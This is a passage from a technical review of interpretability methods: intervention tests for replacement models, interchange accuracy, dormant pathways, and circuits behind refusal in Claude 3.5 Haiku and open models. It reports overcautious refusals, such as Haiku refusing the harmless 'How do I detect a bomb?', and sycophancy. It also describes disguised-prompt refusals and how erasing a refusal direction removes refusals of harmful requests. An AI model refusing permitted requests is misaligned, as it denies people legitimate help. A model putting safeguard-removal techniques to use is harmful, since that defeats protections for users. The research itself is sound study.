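The same caution applies to the test with the most interventions. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports 36,000 interventions on single edges, and the edge's sign almost always matched the sign of the effect. Each intervention compares an edge's weight with the change in the feature at its other end. The researchers tested only the 40 strongest edges in each graph, which are the least likely to have the wrong sign. The result shows that the edge weights are sound approximations, but not that the model works through the longer chains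 of edges.

### Steering strength and the choice of layer

Setting a feature to zero often has little visible effect, so Ameisen and colleagues usually set it to a negative multiple of its activation. On the acronym prompt, a single feature promotes an A in the middle of the acronym. Multiplying its activation by −1 barely changed the output, but multiplying it by −5 changed the output noticeably. When they insert a feature that wasn't active, they often give it a value well above its usual range. They suspect that their features play the roles shown in the graph but capture the model's mechanism incompletely.

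That is plausible, but it weakens the evidence. Going from 1 to −5 times the normal activation is a change six times as large as removing the feature. We can infer the feature's normal contribution only if we assume that the model's response is proportional to the change. Very large changes can also have effects unrelated to the feature's normal role.

Ameisen and colleagues typically try patching several ranges of layers and use the one with the greatest effect, which also makes effects look larger. Suppose suppressing an irrelevant feature shifts the output by a random amount in each range, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of ten such shifts would average about 1.5. Researchers can correct for this by choosing the range on some prompts and measuring the effect on others, or by running the same search on irrelevant features for comparison.

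### An interchange test for a partial replacement model

Ablation and steering show that a feature matters, while in an interchange test researchers also predict which answer should follow. Lindsey and colleagues came close to such a test with the Dallas prompt. They suppressed the "Texas" features in Haiku and put in features for California, and Haiku answered "Sacramento", as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts.

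A full test would repeat such swaps over many prompts, at natural strengths, in both the hybrid and original models. Suppose the claim is that a group $J$ of PLT features at one layer encodes the U.S. state, and that later layers use this information to find the capital.

**Choosing the pairs.** The base $b$ might be the Dallas prompt. The source $s$ should involve a different state and ask a different question, such as the abbreviation of the state containing Oakland. If both prompts asked for a capital, the swapped features might carry the answer "Sacramento" instead of the state. Some sources should involve the same state as the base, such as a prompt about Houston. Swapping in features from that prompt should leave the answer "Austin" unchanged. The original network must answer every prompt correctly before any swap.

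To swap features in the hybrid, we record the activations $z_j(b)$ on the base and $z_j(s)$ on the source for each feature in the group, at matching tokens. We then run the hybrid on the base with the source's values for these features and recompute everything that comes after them.

**Translate the swap into the original.** In the original, we change the MLP's output $y$ by what the swap would add:

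$$y \leftarrow y(b) + \sum_{j \in J} \big(z_j(s) - z_j(b)\big)\, d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the feature's decoder vector. Everything the transcoder failed to capture keeps its base value. For a CLT, the same formula applies at each layer in a patching range. The original's attention should be free to respond, unless the claim is conditional on fixed attention patterns.

**Compare later features.** For a later feature $t$, subtract the guaranteed direct effect from the total change in its preactivation:

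$$k_t = \Delta h_t - \sum_{j \in J} \big(z_j(s) - z_j(b)\big)\, w_{j \to t}$$

The remainder $k_t$ is the knock-on effect, plus any effect of changes in attention or normalisation. If the hybrid works like the original, $k_t$ should be similar in both.

**Compare outputs.** Compute interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that give the predicted answer, once for each model. *PLOT* (2026), which develops a faster way to locate variables in a network, leaves the definition of a matching output to the task. Here it could be whether the capital of the source's state becomes the top prediction. The two scores together indicate where a problem lies:

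| IIA in the hybrid | IIA in the original | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | the features carry the state in both models |
| high | low | the explanation fits the substitute only |
| low | high | the features carry the state, but the hybrid's later layers handle it wrongly |
| low | low | these features don't carry the state, or carry too little of it |

Two controls help interpret the IIA from a feature swap. The first swaps other features of similar number and strength, which should produce a much lower IIA. The second swaps the layer's entire MLP output, which gives a rough idea of the most that swapping features there could achieve. If the whole-output swap works 90 per cent of the time and the feature swap 45 per cent, the features probably miss a large part of what the layer writes about the state.

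A further control checks that the swap changes nothing else. *HyperDAS* (2025) uses the RAVEL benchmark, in which the Cause score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute and the Iso score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. After a swap from Texas to California, for instance, the model should still output D as the first letter of the city's name.

### Has anyone run this test?

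No one seems to have published a run of the full protocol on a large language model. The closest experiment is in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), where Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained a substitute for an existing four-layer model that predicts Python code. Most of the substitute's weights are zero, which makes its circuits small enough to read.

Researchers trained a replacement model together with "bridges", which translate activations between it and the original model before every attention layer and MLP. During training, they also ran hybrids that switch from one model to the other at a bridge, and penalised predictions that differed from the original's. A researcher can then change an activation in the replacement model and use a bridge to make the corresponding change in the original.

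The intervention was tested on two tasks. In the first, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The test string opened with a double quote, and one channel in the replacement model was changed to resemble its value for a single quote. After translation, this change steeply raised the original model's probability of closing the string with a single quote. In the second task, a channel was changed so that a line beginning with "return" looked like one beginning with "while", which should end in a colon. The original model's probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

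These experiments use another input to define a change in the replacement model, then translate that change into the original model, which responds in the predicted direction. But Gao and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary. They chose the channels by hand and report changes in probability instead of interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) over many input pairs.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) covers more models but addresses a narrower question. Part of this benchmark, which spans four tasks and five language models, measures how well different methods locate a known causal variable. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions from examples of the variable, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's ordinary activations. The benchmark doesn't test whether a hybrid responds like the original, and transcoder features might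 do better. Still, its results suggest that a group of features with a convincing label may represent only part of a variable, or may also represent other information.

### What each test can detect

Each kind of test finds some faults in a replacement model and misses others:

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | MLP output that the features don't capture on ordinary inputs | the right output computed by the wrong steps; errors that appear only after an intervention |
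| Output match | errors that build up across layers and change the prediction | errors that cancel; the right answer reached by a different route |
| Replacement and completeness scores | prompts on which error nodes supply much of the influence | features that matter in the graph but not in the original; causes of attention patterns |
| Ablation and steering | features that have no effect on the original | what a feature represents; its contribution at normal strength |
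| Side-by-side perturbation | later layers that respond differently in the two models | a wrong label for a feature; mistakes about attention, if both models freeze it |
| Interchange test | features that don't carry the claimed variable, or that the original uses differently | variables that the chosen pairs don't separate; failures on untested inputs |

Researchers can test what a score detects by making a known change to the original model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a language model's weights to change a fact but kept the CLT from before the edit. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and completeness by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on neighbouring facts that the edit shouldn't have affected. Graph scores can therefore reveal that a replacement model no longer fits the original, and the replacement score is the more sensitive of the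 two. But both fell because more influence came from error nodes, so they wouldn't reveal a mismatch that doesn't increase the errors.

Hu and colleagues found a fault that can be detected by comparing outputs but not by measuring reconstruction error. They trained their transcoder adapters with an additional "bridging" loss. Without it, the error in the model's internal states remained low, but the KL divergence between outputs rose substantially when they replaced only some of the layers.

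An interchange test checks more of the inference from the replacement model to the original network than anything else in the table. It is also the only one that requires researchers to say in advance which variable the features carry. It can't find unknown mechanisms, so graphs are still useful for suggesting what to test.

### How many swaps are enough?

An IIA measured on a few dozen pairs may be far from the true rate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides a way to calculate the uncertainty. The method starts by defining exactly what the score estimates:

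$$F = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\; I \sim \Pi}\Big[d\big(\mathcal{M}_L(X, \omega(I)),\ \mathcal{M}_H(X, I)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_L$ is the original network's output and $\mathcal{M}_H$ is the explanation's output. The input $X$ is drawn from a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $I$ is an intervention on the explanation, drawn from a stated distribution $\Pi$. The map $\omega$ translates $I into an intervention on the network. The function $d$ measures disagreement from 0 to 1. If $d$ can only be 0 or 1, then $F$ is the IIA over the whole population of possible swaps.

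Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives the number of random swaps needed to estimate $F$ within a margin $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A margin of 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence requires $\ln(40)/(2 \times 0.05^2) \approx 738$ swaps. Halving the margin takes about four times as many. With only 20 swaps, the margin would be 30 points either way, so an observed IIA of 80 per cent would be compatible with a true rate of 50 per cent. The state-capital test could supply enough cases, since one city per state already gives 2,450 ordered pairs of different states.

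The formula assumes that researchers fix $n$ in advance. If they keep checking the result and stop when it looks good, the stated confidence no longer holds. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often researchers check. One version adapts to how much the scores vary, so it needs far fewer trials when an explanation rarely fails. For one simplified image classifier, it took 64 trials to establish that $F$ was at least 90 per cent, compared with 1,141 for the version based on Hoeffding's inequality.

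The choice of $\Pi$ can matter more than the sample size. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and made simplified versions that kept half of the 512 units in one layer. Each trial replaced some of the remaining units' values with their values on another image. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of replacement, the best version agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time. When the chance was 50 per cent, agreement fell to 69 per cent, and none of the simplified versions could be shown to reach 90 per cent.

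Both figures are correct, but the first describes mild interventions and the second describes severe ones. A paper reporting that a hybrid "passes intervention tests" therefore needs to specify which features researchers changed, by how much and on which prompts.

The type of intervention can change which of two circuits appears better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of equally large circuits, each made of selected components of the original model. It measures how often the circuit with the better faithfulness score is worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on new examples. On the Greater-Than task, this happened in 4.4 per cent of comparisons when components outside the circuit received values from other inputs. When those components were set to zero instead, the figure was 53.4 per cent, so the score was no better than chance at identifying the better circuit.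 This result favours the interchange test, which also uses values from real inputs.

A narrow interval doesn't mean the test is good. Asiaee stresses that the method estimates a chosen score reliably but can't establish that the score captures the mechanism. If every pair in the state-capital test asked for a capital, even 10,000 swaps would not distinguish features for the state from features for the answer.

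### Do these circuits explain only the substitute?

Šekrst and Geld object that a circuit from a replacement model explains that model first, and explains the original only if the replacement is faithful. They compare this to biologists studying a mouse or a fly to draw conclusions about another species. They argue that matching outputs can't establish that the replacement is faithful.

Intervention tests give the best reply to the objection that a replacement model may misrepresent the original network. In the Dallas experiment, the features came from the transcoder, but Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". If the replacement model had misrepresented Haiku's computation, its predictions would tend to fail in Haiku. Šekrst and Geld conclude that interventions leave the problem "reduced and not removed", because the features that researchers manipulate still belong to the transcoder.

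How much of the problem remains depends on the claim. Very little remains for a claim about what information Haiku's internal state carries, because the evidence comes from Haiku itself, regardless of how the direction was found.

The objection is much stronger against claims about how Haiku gets from one step to the next. The "Sacramento" result shows that a change along certain directions can switch the answer, but not that Haiku's MLPs derive "Texas" from "Dallas" as the graph depicts, or that they use units resembling the transcoder's features. Testing direct edges can't settle this, because they would pass even if those claims were false. The relevant evidence is whether knock-on effects in the original model match those in the hybrid. In the 18-layer model, the match was moderate after one layer and poor after several.

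## How can an intervention test mislead?

An explanation can pass an intervention test for reasons that have little to do with how the original model works. The alignment map may be so flexible that any explanation would fit, or the swap may act through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Conflicting explanations can also pass the same test. Running more swaps reduces the statistical uncertainty in a score but doesn't fix these problems.

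### Does every network match every algorithm?

An interchange test needs an alignment map to determine which part of the activations to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses a linear map, which amounts to rotating the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

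- There are countably many possible inputs, as there are for text.
- Different inputs always produce different states, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. For example, untrained transformers almost always meet the second one if we ignore rounding.

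The network that adds $x$, $y$ and $w$ shows roughly why the result holds. Suppose it computes $x+y$ first, but we want to claim that its intermediate step is $y+w$. Every input produces a different state, so a complicated enough map can identify the input, compute $y+w$ and give that sum its own coordinate. We then swap this coordinate and translate the result back into activations. The new combination of coordinates usually matches no ordinary input, so the map can send it to any unused state, including one from which the network outputs the answer that the $y+w$ explanation predicts. The commuting condition then holds for every swap, but only because the map itself computes $y+w$ and selects states that lead to the predicted outputs.

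Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice by training flexible maps. One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, where guessing gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 50 per cent. On a small network with random weights, their most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent.

The same problem appeared in Pythia, a family of small open language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size from 31 to 410 million parameters, although the two smallest can't do the task even after training. The largest began to learn the task at around training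 step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear map scored close to 100 per cent throughout training. The scores of linear maps followed the model's ability much more closely.

However, the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. The learned maps failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Geiger and colleagues also point out that the maps the theorem requires are contrived and hard to find.

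The usual reply is to restrict the maps. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, use only linear maps because success with a non-linear one is weaker evidence. Sutter and colleagues recommend the same if there is reason to think that the model represents the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do. The lack of known examples is weaker evidence for linearity than it seems, because most researchers have looked only for linear representations. Linear maps may also mislead. In the Pythia experiments, they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have supplied part of the solution.

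### Is a transcoder a restricted map?

A transcoder's encoder is a linear map followed by a threshold, which makes it slightly more flexible than a rotation, and its decoder is linear. The more important restriction is that researchers train the transcoder before they choose an explanation to test. The training data include neither the algorithm nor the answers expected after a swap, so training cannot fit the map to a particular explanation.

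Researchers still have a lot of freedom in choosing features. With 163,840 features in a layer, there are about $10^{45}$ possible groups of ten, and some may pass a test by luck. As with DAS, the remedy is to test the chosen group on new prompts. For the claim that a group of features encodes the U.S. state, researchers could choose the features using prompts about half of the states and test them on prompts about the other half.

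Another control is to repeat the whole procedure for an explanation known to be wrong, or with transcoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If the wrong explanation or the random model scores nearly as well, the original result provides little evidence for the proposed explanation.

The restriction also makes the test fail when a model represents a variable in a way that no small group of features captures.

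### Waking a dormant pathway

Even a linear map can find a direction that changes the output without carrying the information in the normal run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. It has three hidden neurons:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

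The value of $h_1$ changes with the input, but the output ignores it. The output would respond to $h_2$, but $h_2$ is always zero. Only $h_3$ carries the number from input to output. Now take a base of 1 and a source of 5, and patch different parts of the hidden state:

| What we take from the source | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
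| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| both $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

For any pair of numbers, patching along the diagonal, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, works as well as patching $h_3$. The difference between base and source along the diagonal comes entirely from $h_1$, but the patch spreads it over both $h_1$ and $h_2$, which activates $h_2$.

Makelov and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They used DAS to find a direction in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier research had found to contribute little to this task. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100 per cent removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

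Patching along the MLP direction reduced the preference by 46.7 per cent. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output shrank that reduction to 13.5 per cent, and patching all of the MLP's neurons made the preference slightly stronger. By contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, and by 127.5 per cent without the part that has no effect on the relevant attention heads. The researchers expect false positives like the MLP direction to be common in MLPs. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. The researchers found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

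Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, regard these results as facts about distributed representations, not illusions. The toy network can be written as $x - x + x$, which copies the input in two ways, and the diagonal is one of them.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion would reject $h_3$, the direction that everyone considers genuine. When they remove the part of $h_3$ that the output ignores, the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8. But removing that part shortens the vector, and Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the drop larger, but it restores the output to 5, with a hidden state of (1, 1.6, 1.8). The same calculation gives 5 for the diagonal. With rescaling, the test doesn't reject $h_3$, but it also fails to flag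 the diagonal as an illusion, so it can't distinguish the two in this network.

Their objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as finding nothing. The model's preference can fall by a large percentage without changing its answer, as when the correct name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that accounts for nearly half of the preference still matters.

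Part of this dispute is about words. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction between genuine and illusory directions is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer would swap their roles. The GPT-2 experiment supports the claim that changing this direction can shift the output, but not the claim that the MLP normally supplies the information, because replacing all of the MLP's activations had no such effect. Two parts of the MLP could still carry the information and cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be common.

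Transcoder features raise a similar worry. DAS reads and writes along the same direction, while a transcoder feature reads with its encoder and writes with its decoder. Suppose a feature fires on mentions of California and its decoder promotes "Sacramento". Swapping it into the Dallas prompt could change the answer even if the original MLP never writes along that decoder direction. Low reconstruction error makes this less likely, because a feature that writes something the MLP doesn't adds to the error unless another feature cancels it.

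Researchers can also check the swap directly. The change it adds should appear in the difference between the MLP's own outputs on the two prompts. If swapping a few features changes the answer but swapping the MLP's entire output doesn't, the feature swap may be acting through a dormant pathway.

### States that the model never visits

On ordinary inputs, the hidden state of the copying network always has the form $(x, 0, x)$. Neither successful patch produces such a state. Patching $h_3$ gives $(1, 0, 5)$, but the mismatch between $h_1$ and $h_3$ is harmless because the output doesn't depend on $h_1$. The diagonal patch gives $(3, 2, 1)$, where $h_2$ is 2 instead of its usual 0, and this does affect the output. An unusual state is therefore a problem only if the way it differs from ordinary states affects what later layers compute.

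In practice, interventions often put a model into states unlike those it reaches on ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compares natural activations with those produced by three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of prompts, editing sparse autoencoder features, and DAS. It measures the gap with the Earth Mover's Distance, roughly the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For every method, the gap was larger than that between two samples of natural activations. This can happen even when the intervention changes behaviour as predicted, so a high IIA doesn't show that the model's activations stayed close to natural ones.

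With a learned map such as DAS, researchers can add a penalty to the training loss for states far from natural ones. The natural states should ideally come from prompts on which the variable has the new value without intervention. The penalty reduces the risk of a misleading result but doesn't remove it, because even a small deviation can matter if later layers are sensitive to it.

A transcoder isn't trained on swapped features, so researchers can only check the result of a swap afterwards. After swapping California features into the Dallas prompt, they could compare the model's activations with those from a prompt about the capital of the state containing Oakland. If the two sets of activations are much further apart than those from two ordinary prompts about California, the swap may have changed more than the state's name.

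The problem gets harder when more transcoders follow the swap in later layers. Suppose a later MLP contains a neuron that writes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u-3)$, and $u$ never exceeds 2 on ordinary text, so the neuron never fires there. A transcoder can leave this neuron out without increasing reconstruction error. If a swap then raises $u$ to 5, the original MLP writes 2 and the transcoder writes nothing.

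This would count as a failure of the transcoder in an intervention test. But the neuron plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour, so the transcoder is the better guide to how the model normally works. In other cases, the original responds sensibly to an unfamiliar state and the transcoder doesn't. We can't tell which of these has happened just from disagreement after a swap.

Researchers can't entirely avoid unfamiliar combinations in swaps, but they can vary how unusual the combinations are. For example, they could start with swaps between very similar prompts at natural strengths, then move to less similar prompts. If the hybrid and the original respond differently only to the most unusual swaps, unfamiliar states are a likely cause. If they respond differently even to the mildest swaps, the transcoder probably computes its output differently from the component it replaces.

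### When several circuits pass

In the copying network, both $h_3$ and the diagonal pass every single-direction swap, so those swaps can't show which one determines the output. If either one alone did, patching both at once would give 5, but it gives 9. Each explanation is right only if the other direction keeps its base value.

In tiny networks, researchers can list every possible subcircuit, meaning the neurons and connections left after deleting the rest. In one network trained to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of two neurons each, several subcircuits gave the right answer on every input. Some of them weren't contained in one another, so they were distinct circuits rather than larger and smaller versions of the same one.

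Further tests reduced the number of candidates but didn't settle on one:

- **Inputs and outputs.** Adding noise to the inputs or making them ten times larger didn't clearly separate the two leading candidates.
- **Interventions.** Changing neurons that a subcircuit shares with the full network slightly favoured one of the two. With extreme values, most subcircuits passed, probably because the neurons had reached their maximum output. Extreme changes to the neurons outside a subcircuit made all of the subcircuits fail.
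- **Transplants.** The researchers then moved a subcircuit's activations as a whole from one input to another. Several subcircuits were both sufficient for the right answer and necessary for it. Testing whether the rest of the network could restore or disrupt the answer finally singled out one set of neurons, but different ways of connecting those neurons still tied.

Similar searches have found that different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of a network, can explain the network's behavior equally well. Making the network larger didn't remove these ties. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, so a circuit that passes an intervention test in one may have untried alternatives that would also pass.

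Even more rival circuits are possible when a circuit explains only part of a behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour, and that it is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Components outside the circuit may handle unusual cases or make the behaviour more robust. If the components' contributions to the variance add up, two circuits that each explain 70 per cent could share components that account for only 40 per cent.

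When two graphs predict an intervention's result equally well, the evidence for a step they share can still be good. For example, both might include a "Texas" step but differ in how Haiku recognises Dallas. To choose between them, researchers need a swap for which the two graphs predict different answers. If researchers can't find one, they should report both graphs.

### The choice of ablation method

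The ranking of rival circuits can also depend on how researchers remove everything else. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes an ablation method as a set of six choices:

1. how finely to divide the model, for example into attention heads or sparse features
2. whether to remove components or the connections between them
3. what to put in their place, such as zero, an average, noise or values from another input
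4. which tokens to change
5. whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
6. whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

The options listed in the paper combine into 384 possible methods. Every circuit study that it compares used a different one.

The result of an intervention can depend heavily on the value used to replace a component. Suppose a circuit contributes 2 to the correct answer's logit, and a component outside the circuit always contributes 1. If we set the outside component to zero, the logit falls from 3 to 2, and the circuit seems to explain 67 per cent of it. If we set the component to its average, the logit stays at 3, and the circuit seems to explain all of it. Both results are correct, because zeroing measures what produces the whole logit, while averaging measures what makes it vary between inputs.

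With a replacement model, researchers must also choose how to handle the error terms. If they remove every feature outside a circuit but keep the stored errors, those errors may produce much of the answer, and the circuit's score will then overstate what its features contribute. It is therefore worth reporting the score both with the stored errors and with the errors set to their average.

### Do reconstruction scores avoid these problems?

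A reconstruction score involves no alignment and no change to the original model's state, so flexible alignment maps, dormant pathways and the choice of ablation method can't distort it. Measuring reconstruction error also avoids unfamiliar states if the test text is ordinary. Measuring output match doesn't avoid them completely, because the substitutes' errors build up across layers.

However, reconstruction scores are worse than intervention tests for distinguishing between rival explanations. Both transcoders for the hand-built XOR network had zero reconstruction error, but a single swap revealed a difference between them.

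## Do replacement circuits explain why a model refuses?

Replacement circuits partly explain some refusals. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they show which features lead to a refusal on a few prompts, and interventions confirm some of these links. The circuits don't yet show that Haiku refuses because it has recognised harm. On disguised requests, the graphs can also fail to show where the refusal came from.

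### The refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku refused. It will advertise either one alone, so the refusal seems to depend on an inference about the combination. Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I", so the researchers traced the attribution graph back from that token.

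The graph for the plain question "How do I make a bomb?" has the same general shape. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These combine with "make" to activate "making a bomb" features, which in turn activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. The dangerous-weapons features and features for the chat format together activate a group of features related to harmful requests and refusals, and this group promotes "I".

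To see whether the pattern is general, Lindsey and colleagues used their cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) connection weights, which link features and don't depend on any one prompt. They found features for particular harms, such as backdoors in hacking, upstream of a general harmful-request feature, and refusal features downstream of it. They also made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused.

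The features for particular harms fire mostly on ordinary text, while the general ones fire mostly in chats where the user asks for something harmful. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that Haiku learned about separate harms in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and that fine-tuning later connected them to a general "harmful request" representation.

The evidence for these links varies a lot:

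| Claimed link | Evidence | Tested in Haiku itself? |
|---|---|---|
| features on the bleach prompt cause the refusal | removing key groups of features and reading Haiku's reply | yes |
| "making a bomb" leads to "harmful request" and then refusal | activating a "make a bomb" feature | yes, at unusual strength |
| many particular harms feed general harmful-request features | weights of the CLT | no |
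| harmful-request features feed dozens of refusal features | weights of the CLT and influence in 200 graphs | no |
| fine-tuning created these links | the kinds of text on which the features fire | no |

CLTs trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features, which also seems to support the last link. But a CLT trained on few refusals would be unlikely to learn such features even if the model had them.

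The "make a bomb" experiment is the most informative. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a prompt that disguised the word "bomb", and Haiku wrote the word out and started to comply before it refused. They suspected that Haiku had worked out the word but hadn't yet connected it with a request to make a bomb. When they activated a "make a bomb" feature on that word, the harmful-request features became active and Haiku could refuse immediately. Activating features for "bomb" in more general contexts, at any strength, raised the probability of refusal to 6 per cent at most.

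So the effect seems specific to making a bomb, as the graph predicts. However, the researchers set the feature to ten times the activation it had later in the same reply. The intervention also produced a refusal only when attention patterns could change, so the effect depends partly on a mechanism that the graph leaves out.

### When the graph can't show where a refusal came from

Haiku also refused a request, written in scrambled spelling and random capitals, for a macro that searches files for passwords. Refusal features were active just before the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which made the origin of the refusal impossible to trace. Haiku might have used the same circuit it uses for plain requests or a completely different one.

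Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a second case where the graph was more useful. The prompt spelled out "B O M B" letter by letter and asked how to make one, and Haiku refused. The graph showed a familiar path from the letters to "bomb", then to harmful requests and then to "I". But it contained no features specific to making a bomb, and "make" had little influence. One "bomb" feature did promote several harmful-request features, but it fired even more strongly on "How do I detect a bomb?", which Haiku answers. Apart from that feature, the early harmful-request features traced back largely to error nodes.

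If "make" had little influence, replacing it with "detect" shouldn't change the response. The researchers tried this, and Haiku refused the harmless request in almost the same words, saying that it doesn't give advice about creating explosives. It also refused "How do I detect a B O M B?". Recognising a request to make a bomb therefore doesn't explain why Haiku refused these prompts, although its reply suggests that it does.

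The graph helped Anthropic's researchers discover this, but it didn't show what did cause the refusal. They speculate that Haiku learned to refuse spelled-out words because such words resemble jailbreaks seen in training, but they found no feature that would confirm this.

The same experiments show that an explanation of refusal depends on how its features are labelled. One feature labelled "harmful request" reached 79 per cent of its reference maximum on "How do I make a bomb?" and 78 per cent on "What's in The Anarchist Cookbook?", which is a question about a book's contents. The feature may respond to a family of topics more than to harmful intent, in which case its label is too strong.

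### Evidence that doesn't need a substitute

Researchers can also study refusal in the original model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported in 2024 that each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters had one direction in its residual stream that controlled refusal. Erasing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

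*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found several geometrically different refusal directions, although steering along any of them has much the same effect on how often a model refuses. Consistent with this, the decoder vectors of Haiku's refusal features fall loosely into several groups, which Lindsey and colleagues took as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

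A direction that changes behaviour need not be one that the model normally uses. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, examined this problem in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. Let $h$ be the residual stream at a middle layer and $v$ a refusal direction of length 1. The refusal coordinate is

$$r = v^\top h$$

They searched 260,956 earlier connections, or edges, for those that produce this coordinate. An edge is what one component contributes to the input of another. They ranked the edges by comparing normal runs on harmful prompts with runs in which they had removed the refusal direction throughout the model. A connected set of 699 edges, about 0.3 per cent of the total, was enough to reconstruct 98.8 per cent of the difference in the coordinate.

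They then tested whether the coordinate carries the effect of these early computations on refusal. For this they used a different set, the 3,000 highest-ranked edges. Disrupting them lowered the refusal score, the log-odds of a refusal at the end of the prompt, from 4.943 to −9.734. Disrupting random sets of edges barely changed it. When they restored only the refusal coordinate and left everything else disrupted, the score rose to 4.099. The share of the loss recovered was

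$$\frac{4.099 - (-9.734)}{4.943 - (-9.734)} \approx 94.2\%$$

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu acknowledge that they studied one model and restored the coordinate for one score at the end of the prompt. Their search returns one good circuit, and others may exist. The 699 edges rebuild the coordinate after an artificial intervention, which doesn't establish how a harmful prompt normally produces it. They also say that the 94.2 per cent figure doesn't mean that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

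Their results for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, suggest that the caution is justified. They compared the model's preferences on the same questions with and without instructions to be sycophantic. Replacing only the sycophancy coordinate with its value from the other run removed 29.7 per cent of the difference in preferences, while replacing the whole state at that layer removed 80.8 per cent. In the refusal experiment, they disrupted the model by removing the same direction they later restored, so a high recovery is less surprising. They did not do an equivalent swap between natural harmful and harmless requests, which might well give a lower figure.

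They also found a set of later edges that carries almost all of the effect of steering refusal, but they don't claim that the model uses the same edges when it isn't steered. This is much like the problem of dormant pathways, and it can arise without a transcoder.

### Do directions and graphs agree?

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) used both methods to study how models respond when people disclose suicidal thoughts, a situation where refusing to engage can itself be a safety failure. The researchers built refusal directions from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, excluding any that mentioned suicide or self-harm.

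The directions still predicted which disclosures the models would refuse, and they also had a causal effect. In Phi-4-mini, removing the direction reduced explicit refusals of disclosures from 20–31 per cent, depending on the dataset, to below 1 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. But the responses didn't become safer overall. In five of six comparisons, a larger share of responses had at least one problem, such as failing to notice signs of distress.

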